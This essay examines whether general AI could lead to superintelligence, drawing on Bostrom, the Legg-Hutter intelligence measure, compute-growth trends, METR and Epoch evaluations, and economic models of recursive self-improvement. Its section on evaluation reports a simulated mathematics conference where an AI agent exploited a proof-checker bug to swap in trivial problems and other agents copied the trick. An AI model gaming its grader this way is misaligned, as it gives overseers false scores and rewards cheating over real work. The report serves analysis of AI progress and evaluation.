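# Could work on general AI produce a superintelligence, and could humans understand its goals and powers?

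## What general AI and superintelligence mean, and what it is to understand a mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in almost all domains. People have speculated about such machines for about as long as computing has existed. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Over the last decade, AGI has gone from a remote idea to a stated goal of the largest AI companies.

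Would building AI of human-level generality lead to systems far more capable than people? And could people work out what such a system wants and what it can do, when nearly everything they know about wanting things and seeking power they learned from other people? Writers use the key terms in these questions in different senses, so the definitions come first.

### Smarter than whom?

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect that would far outdo even the most gifted people at almost everything, from creative work in science to getting on with others and judging wisely. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they do worse than one brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

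Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the better-known version of his definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition doesn't depend on what the intellect runs on or whether it is conscious. A program that only plays chess doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because chess is one domain. But "humans" could mean the average person, the best specialist in each field, or thousands of specialists working together, so whether a system meets the definition could depend on which reading is used.

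*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues published in June 2026 and since revised, places AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It chooses the most demanding definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. One reason is that a single AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so comparing it with one person would mean little.

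Comparing a superintelligence with groups of people is difficult because people grow more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying the human group as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat that group in a tenth of the time or less. Even ten thousand people would put in 100,000 person-years over the decade, so the superintelligence would have to outdo the output of a whole research field in about a year.

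Nobody could actually hold this contest; its numbers are meant to show how much more capable "far more capable" is. The authors also considered counting a system as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set this test aside because it might set a much higher bar, and because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer matter, when somebody would still have to use the system for things that people find worthwhile.

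What an argument has to prove depends on the threshold chosen for superintelligence. A system that matched but did not exceed human experts in every field would already have broader expertise than any living person, yet Genewein and colleagues place it between AGI and superintelligence. An argument that AGI leads to a machine smarter than any individual could therefore be convincing and still fall far short of showing that AGI leads to superintelligence in the strict sense.

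Real systems also fit these levels badly, because their abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs that have generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checkable proofs, but they also list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI. The first AGI will therefore already be well above human level at many things.

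### Speed, numbers and quality

A system could exceed people in more than one way, and Bostrom's book separates three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the book's example of a simulated human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis estimate is reasonable, since four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of unbroken thought.

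A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded collectives of people. His later definition allows them, but present-day companies and scientific communities still fall short because they are not good enough at enough things.

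Adding more people helps with different work than making one person faster. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Groups do best when a problem splits into parts that people can solve and check separately.

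A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. In Bostrom's comparison, its intelligence would exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceeds that of chimpanzees, elephants or dolphins. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and chimpanzees can be trained intensively for years, yet none of them acquires complex language or long-range planning. Something in the design of the human brain makes the difference.

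Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the other two. But some would be much harder to understand than others. Given enough years, an ordinary human could follow the thoughts of a very fast human mind, but might not be able to follow those of a quality superintelligence.

### A scale from random button-pressing upwards

Phrases like "smarter in kind" are open to the objection that nobody has defined intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define it with a formula. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Both men also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which uses their formula as its measure of intelligence.

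They then made each part exact. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation together with a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice after a while if the coins were biased and would change its guess. Almost any game, test or job fits this mould. The score of an agent is

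$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, which means any rule that turns the history so far into a next action. A program qualifies, and so does a person pushing buttons.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
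- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one that needs 20 bits.

Environments have to be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

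The result is a single score for any agent, which makes intelligence a continuum. An agent that does slightly better in one environment scores slightly higher, and no step in the scale marks the human level. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned reward scores higher. It also outscores Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels in one environment but does badly in nearly all others. Learners that remember more and plan further ahead score higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward, has the top score. Legg and Hutter could not say where a human falls. AGI and superintelligence are therefore two regions on the same scale, which is why Genewein and colleagues are content to define both loosely.

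No computer can calculate the score exactly, because finding $K$ requires finding the shortest program that describes an environment. Testing every shorter program doesn't work, because some never stop, and no general method can distinguish a program that will run forever from one that is merely slow. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning in practice that a tester can approach the true value but never reach it. Legg and Hutter had suggested approximating it by generating random programs, using them as test environments, and weighting the agent's results by program length.

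*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula's weights. This is a serious objection, because different weights could rank the same agents differently. Legg and Hutter concede a smaller version of the problem, because $K$ depends somewhat on the programming language used to measure it, and that choice can change the ranking. Genewein and colleagues also mention the concern that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters in the actual world.

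None of these objections counts against the claim that ability comes in degrees with no natural stop at the human level. But even if that claim is true, it doesn't follow that higher levels are easy or hard to reach. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing to improve steadily. We would need evidence to determine whether more practical routes exist.

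The formula also doesn't measure what an agent itself wants. Each environment sets the goal through its reward, and the agent's score depends only on how well it achieves that goal.

### How developers make a language model

Developers also use reward to build actual AI systems. The leading ones are based on large language models, which developers train in two main stages.

The first stage is pretraining. A neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, receives text from the internet and other sources. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any kind of text, which requires a good deal of knowledge about the world and the people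 who wrote the text.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces answers or carries out tasks, and a rule called a reward function gives each result a numerical score. The function might check whether a piece of code runs, or estimate which of two replies a person would prefer. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many models also learn at this stage to write out their reasoning before the answer, which is called a chain of thought.

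Developers choose the text and the rewards, and the training procedure sets the model's numbers. No one writes the model's goals or methods into it line by line. Developers have a complete record of the resulting system and can copy it perfectly, but the record has no labels showing what any given number is for.

### Four ways to comprehend a chess engine

Whether having the complete record of a system counts as understanding it depends on what "understanding" means. A chess engine is enough to distinguish four meanings. Suppose a club player plays Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

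She might try to predict Deep Blue's moves. She will get the obvious recaptures right, but she cannot predict its moves over a whole game.

Predicting the outcome is far easier. She is going to lose, and she knows it before the first move.

She also knows its final goal, which is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Deep Blue's final goal is checkmate. If it tries to capture her rook, that is an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps to reach a final one. Deep Blue will give up a rook of its own if doing so brings checkmate closer.

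Understanding a chess engine also means understanding its reasons and concepts, including why it plays a particular move at a particular point. The engine chooses by searching through millions of positions, which no human can hold in mind, and there may be no shorter explanation of its choice. A commentator's account of the move in terms of a weak king or an open file may still be useful, but it doesn't describe how the engine chose.

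Someone can have one of these kinds of understanding without another. Our player can predict the result of the game but not the moves. An engineer with a second Deep Blue in the same state could use it to predict nearly every move without understanding the point of any of them. The engineer's case also applies to language models, since their developers can run as many copies as they like.

Chess is also an easier case in other ways. The rules are fixed, everything that matters happens on the board, and the goal is public because the programmers put it there. A language model acts in an open world, and whatever goals it has came out of training. That makes outcomes harder to predict. The club player can say how the game will end only because she knows Deep Blue's goal. Someone who knew that a superintelligence would succeed, but not at what, could say very little about how things would turn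 out.

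## Getting past human level by scale, copying and cooperation

The human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and what it has learned is lost when the person dies. Computers have none of these limits. In chess and Go, programs caught up with the best human players and kept improving, because people had not reached the limit of either game. Genewein and colleagues similarly think that general AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least once many systems work together. Progress would instead stop when extra computing power became unaffordable or no longer helped.

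### What digital minds can do that brains can't

Computers have several advantages over brains, and all of them grow as hardware improves. A chess program has these advantages too, but a million copies of it can still only play chess. The advantages matter much more in a system that can do most kinds of mental work.

One is speed. Language models can already take in several books in seconds, and faster chips, or more chips running in parallel, would also speed up their reasoning. A general system could get through a year of reading and analysis in a week, but it would still have to wait for experiments that take a fixed time, such as growing cells in a dish.

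A general system could also surpass people by remembering more. A person who wants to combine immunology with statistics usually has to find a colleague, but a general system could draw on both literatures at once, along with much else it has read.

Exact copying probably makes the biggest difference. Each human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Developers who have trained one AI system can copy both its program and its memory, so the second costs only the hardware to run it. They can also pause a copy, restore it from a backup or move it to a better machine. Once one system can do an engineer's job, the number of such engineers depends on how many computers are available to run copies.

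Copies can also pool what they learn. People pass on knowledge by compressing it into words, which others must then read and practise. AI systems can keep complete records of what they observed and did, and train on each other's records. Identical copies can even average the changes that training makes to their parameters. However, Genewein and colleagues point out that a record of someone else's actions may lack the causal information that a learner needs to make its own decisions.

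Brains may keep some advantages. They might use energy more efficiently than digital chips ever will. Genewein and colleagues also cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can transmit everything may not need such abstractions, and so may never form them.

None of this requires any single copy to be smarter than a person. Speed and copying lead most directly to what Bostrom calls speed and collective superintelligence. His third form, quality superintelligence, would need more than speed and copying.

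### Ten billion times more computing in ten years

How far these advantages go depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends over roughly the last decade. The right-hand column below extends each trend for another ten years.

| Trend | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
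|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | about 58 times |
| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5 times | about 9,500 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | about 59,000 times |
| All three together | 11.25 times | about 32 billion times |

Genewein and colleagues round the yearly growth factor down to 10, which gives ten-billion-fold growth over the decade. The world could then run more copies of each AI system running today than there are people.

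Spending growth will probably slow first, because spending can't grow 9,500-fold in any economy like the present one. An industry that spent $100 billion this year would have to spend about $950 trillion a year ten years from now, several times what the whole world now produces. Computing power per dollar has grown at about the rate in the table for six decades. Progress in algorithms is harder to measure, but some estimates are as high as sixfold a year, so the table may understate it.

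Even without it, the other two trends together would cut computing costs by a factor of four every year, or about a million in ten years, according to Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten.

Nobody knows, though, how much ability AI gains from more effective compute. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before, tenfold growth every year would add one step a year, and ten-billion-fold growth would add ten steps. If ability instead rose in proportion to effective compute, it would also grow ten-billion-fold. Genewein and colleagues consider both of these possible, and anything in between.

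Extra compute can help less than expected, and chess is one example. No computer could ever examine every possible game, so strong programs win by having good ways of deciding which moves to ignore. Developing those took better methods as well as bigger machines.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a related finding from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR compared what people and AI agents achieve with the same money on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Six models took part, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. METR estimated that human contributors need about $2,500 of working time for each 1% gain in speed. The best models were better value than people on small budgets, but people were better value above a threshold of at most about $3,300. Extra spending on AI therefore ran into diminishing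 returns sooner than extra spending on people, though this was a single task that volunteers had already optimised heavily, and newer models may do better.

### Three routes past AGI

The most familiar route is to build larger models and let them reason for longer. As developers add computing power, data and adjustable numbers in the network, the model's prediction errors fall along a fairly regular curve, so researchers have often been able to forecast a large model's performance from smaller ones. Data has to grow along with the model. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed larger models that had trained on too little text.

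This route could stall in several ways. Developers may run out of good text to train on. Current models soon stop benefiting from extra reasoning time, and a bigger model needs more compute for each step of reasoning. Extra compute also doesn't remove limits in a model's design, such as a cap on how much text it can consider at once.

New learning methods could remove some of those limits. The numbers in a typical language model stop changing when its training ends. It can consult notes, but it doesn't get better at a job over several months as a new employee does. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported on a test that uses a complex board game. The results suggest that AI still struggles to learn from experience.

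Research might produce systems that learn continually, or that need far less data or energy. Genewein and colleagues think that AGI will need some extensions of today's methods, but they also see some theoretical grounds for thinking that better prediction and planning would be enough. AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of the Legg-Hutter scale, is in essence a perfect predictor combined with perfect planning, and developers already train language models to predict. They call this argument incomplete, and it includes no dates. Nobody can forecast when a fundamentally new method will arrive.

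The third route is a collective of AGI-level agents, which requires enough hardware to run a great many of them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. This is an upper bound and assumes that the agents run on cheap models. They would fall short of AGI, but the estimate gives an idea of the scale that hardware already allows.

A large group can do things that its members can't. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he'd had to hunt or farm for his food. AI groups might also organise themselves in ways that people can't. A human company needs layers of managers because no one person can talk to 50,000 employees, but an AGI chief executive more or less could. Other AI systems might coordinate through markets, buying and selling specialised services.

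Human groups benefit from their members' different training and experience, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all have the same blind spots. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's AI teams gain mainly from working in parallel and only a little from specialising. False beliefs can also spread quickly through such a group.

Of these routes, collectives of AI agents seem to need the fewest new ideas once AGI exists. Millions of human-level agents, each thinking many times faster than a person, would very probably beat a research field of tens of thousands of experts at any work that can easily be split up. To count as superintelligent under the strict definition, they would have to do so at virtually all tasks, and nobody has measured how much of the hardest work can be split up this way. A fourth route, recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, could speed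 up the other three.

### Shortages of text, money and tests

The supply of new human writing grows more slowly than the models that train on it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that good text will run out later this decade. Models that train carelessly on their own output can get worse.

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero suggests a way round the data shortage. It played against itself, used search to find better moves than its first guesses, and trained on the results, so that each version started from a higher level than the last. Developers can do something similar with language models wherever there is an easy and reliable check, such as running a program or verifying a proof. It's much harder to see what could provide such a check for historical judgement or political advice. A data shortage is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it everywhere.

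Money and energy are a more general constraint. Larger training runs need more chips and electricity, and moving data between thousands of chips can take longer than the calculations themselves. The usual reply is that revenue from AI will pay for its growth while better methods reduce the cost. The price of existing abilities is falling, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone can afford the training runs that new abilities need. Stewart cites a finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and that the company says it beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

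METR looked for such obstacles while working at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026, with access to data on training, computing and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw nothing in algorithms, computing power or data that would greatly slow progress over the next twelve months. This is the best available evidence against an imminent stall, but it's weak. METR said it had no confidence in the conclusion, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

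Evaluation may be a harder problem than data or money. Training needs a way to tell good work from bad. People can't reliably grade work that is better than any human's, and a system trained to score well may find flaws in an automatic grader.

Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures. When the agents struggled, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly among the agents. Some reported the cheating to the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats. Training new models on those scores would have rewarded cheating rather than mathematics.

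In some fields, developers can test AI systems even when no human can mark their work. They can compare chess programs far beyond human level by having them play one another. AI could also write new tests, or developers could judge a system by whether it advances science. That last test would be hard to fake but slow, since it may take years to show that a scientific idea is valuable. Nobody yet has a practical test of general ability above human level, and Genewein and colleagues treat this as a serious threat to continued progress.

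### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, has proposed a deeper obstacle. Language models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force, gene and price. Lerchner hypothesizes that these models can recombine such concepts endlessly but may not be able to form fundamentally new ones. If so, the rapid progress of recent years has come from mastering what people already know how to describe, and it could slow once that runs out.

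If a modern model were trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, its training data would include no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that such a model could derive general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

That seems right, but it proves less than it appears to, because no human made that jump either. Physicists spent more than two centuries thinking, building instruments and running experiments between Newton's *Principia* and general relativity. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, from Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's experiments to universal gravitation. Nobody has run either test at full scale, because far too little writing survives from before Newton's time.

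Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested a test that avoids part of this problem. The test gives an AI system the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and asks it to come up with general relativity. Hassabis said in 2025 that current systems would clearly fail. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI's achievements so far, including new proofs and AlphaGo's surprise move against Lee Sedol, have mostly come within frameworks that people supplied.

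Lerchner's own argument for the barrier is philosophical. He holds that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, and that only an experiencing agent can connect symbols with physical reality. Someone who rejects the claim about experience could still accept the more modest claim that text is a poor source of new concepts. If text is the problem, a possible remedy is to let systems learn from cameras, instruments and their own experiments.

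With this remedy, a system could propose new laws of nature at digital speed but could test them only as fast as chemicals react and organisms grow, so progress might be no faster than experimental science allows. Even if the barrier proved permanent for single systems, AI would still benefit from speed, memory and copying. The barrier is therefore a better argument against a quality superintelligence than against a collective one.

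### Where general capability stood at the end of 2026

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress. It measures software tasks by how long skilled people need to do them, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, reached about 30 seconds, GPT-4 reached 4 minutes, GPT-5 about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about 12 hours, according to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The newsletter Faster, Please! reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours.

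METR was by then running out of tasks hard enough for the best models to fail. Its margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the tasks cover software development, not general intelligence.

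The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score all of them, that none involves working with other agents and that few carry a penalty for mistakes. He also considers the sample of people who supplied the human times too small and unrepresentative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI completes much shorter pieces of real work than the chart implies, and that the gap is growing. These criticisms are good reasons not to read "16 hours" as two days of an employee's job, but they don't account for a rise from 30 seconds to 12 hours on broadly the same kind of task.

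The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one scale, so it can compare models even after the best of them score near the maximum on older tests. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, while models without such reasoning have gained only 6 points a year. This suggests that reasoning methods contributed a good deal to the rise, although developers were also increasing their computing power over the same period.

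GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Jaeho Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Such small differences mean little because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Pro, a score of 161.3 with a range from 158.4 to 170.3.

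Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method to better estimate this uncertainty, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). Tim H found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the new scores depend on how the calculation treats perfect results. This weakness will matter more as perfect results become more common. The index also has no mark for human level, so a score of 166 isn't enough to tell whether a model is close to AGI.

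ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing how a model handles something new. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions but that people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That run used ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. The 37-point gap means the test measures the model and its software together. The higher score also leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

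The newest evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR's work at Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR warned that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain. Much of the case for a speed-up also depends on models that the public can't use. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump at Claude Mythos. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is sure that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it.

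## Whether AI research done by AI would feed on itself

Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, and most technologies contribute a little to their own improvement. AI could contribute far more, because it is learning to do research. How far this feedback could go depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

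The early steps of Good's argument nearly follow from his definition, but his conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion does not, because each new machine could improve on the last by a smaller and smaller amount. Good also started from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so he didn't explain how to get there from AGI.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in separate steps. It has three premises:

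1. There will be AI of human-level intelligence.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He was describing what would happen without "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

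He supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can improve to make more intelligent AI. Some methods are not extendible. Parents have always produced human-level intelligence without learning how to produce greater intelligence, and someone could copy a brain into a computer without learning how to build a better one. Machine learning does look extendible, since developers keep getting better models by adding data, computing power and new training techniques.

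The third premise needs the same kind of step to repeat many times. If people can build a system slightly smarter than themselves, that system should be able to build one slightly smarter again. This leads to superintelligence only if the steps don't shrink too quickly, so Chalmers's whole argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

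Chalmers describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation would be smarter than the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

He gives little evidence for proportionality. He points out that relatively small differences between people can have large effects on what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing important. But this single comparison within the human range doesn't show whether the hundredth step would be as large as the first, after the easy discoveries have run out.

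### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

A simple growth model turns the proportionality thesis into a number. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, or how much it can do on given hardware, and let $R$ be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. The returns to research, $r$, are the number of times $A$ doubles when $R$ doubles once. If both start at 1, then

$$A = R^{\,r}$$

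Now suppose AI takes over all the research while the hardware stays the same. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to $A$.

Each time $A$ doubles, the next doubling requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last one did. But twice as many AI researchers are now available to supply it. Each doubling therefore takes

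$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the one before. At $r = 0.7$, for example, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much effort, which a doubled workforce takes 35% longer to supply. At $r = 1.2$ it needs only about 1.8 times as much, so it takes 11% less time.

If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go as follows:

| Returns to research | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
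|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| r = 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| r = 0.7 | 8.1 months | 87 months | 321 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take a little over three years at $r = 1.2$ and nearly 27 years at $r = 0.7$. Even at $r = 0.7$, the loop speeds progress greatly, because ten doublings would take almost 6,000 years if the number of researchers never grew.

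When $r$ is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. At $r = 1.2$, infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for this extreme case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up, even temporarily, without extra people or hardware.

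No real software could double in efficiency forever, because there must be some best possible program for a given set of chips. Returns would fall as AI came close to it. The model is useful for showing what happens before then.

### What r might be

Researchers can estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which makes $r$ equal to 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. They stress that the calculation is very rough.

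Small changes to the data can move $r$ well away from 1. The threefold figure comes from a study of pretraining, but Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 2.5-fold yearly growth for the largest training runs and tenfold growth for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still tripled each year, $r$ would be about 0.8 on the first estimate and 2.1 on the second. Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at the leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year, but outsiders don't know how many of those staff do research or how the labs divide spending between people and experiments.

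Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also studied returns to research in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu conclude from that work that returns high enough for an intelligence explosion are possible, but the evidence is imperfect and varies by setting.

Past progress may also lead us to overestimate what software can achieve on fixed hardware. Algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements help only when developers also have more computing power. If so, AI researchers could discover better algorithms and then have to wait for machines big enough to use them. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed algorithms for large machines because they expected to have them, and might have found other improvements if computing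 power had stopped growing.

### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A million AI scientists sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. They could learn more from the same chips by thinking harder before each experiment, since one well-designed experiment can sometimes replace ten careless ones, and they can sometimes use a small model to predict how a large one will behave.

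Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion on fixed hardware then requires only that $r$ be above 1. If it is below 1, extra labour soon adds almost nothing. An explosion would then be possible only if each advance made the next so much easier that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible.

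If the elasticity is exactly 1, the required value of $r$ depends on labour's share of research costs. One estimate is that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share, $r$ would have to be above 3.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they looked at how strongly the companies shifted from people towards computers. Their estimate was 2.58, which means labour can substitute for computing power quite easily.

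They then repeated the calculation, assuming that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. They replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments.

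The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs 10%. The two sources may define research and training differently, but the gap is very large. A fixed ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments never changes, although the second calculation depends on that number.

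People could also become a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that complement one another, some of which only humans can do. AI can improve by becoming cheaper to run or by taking over more of the human-only tasks. In such a model, making AI cheaper soon stops helping unless it also takes over more of those tasks.

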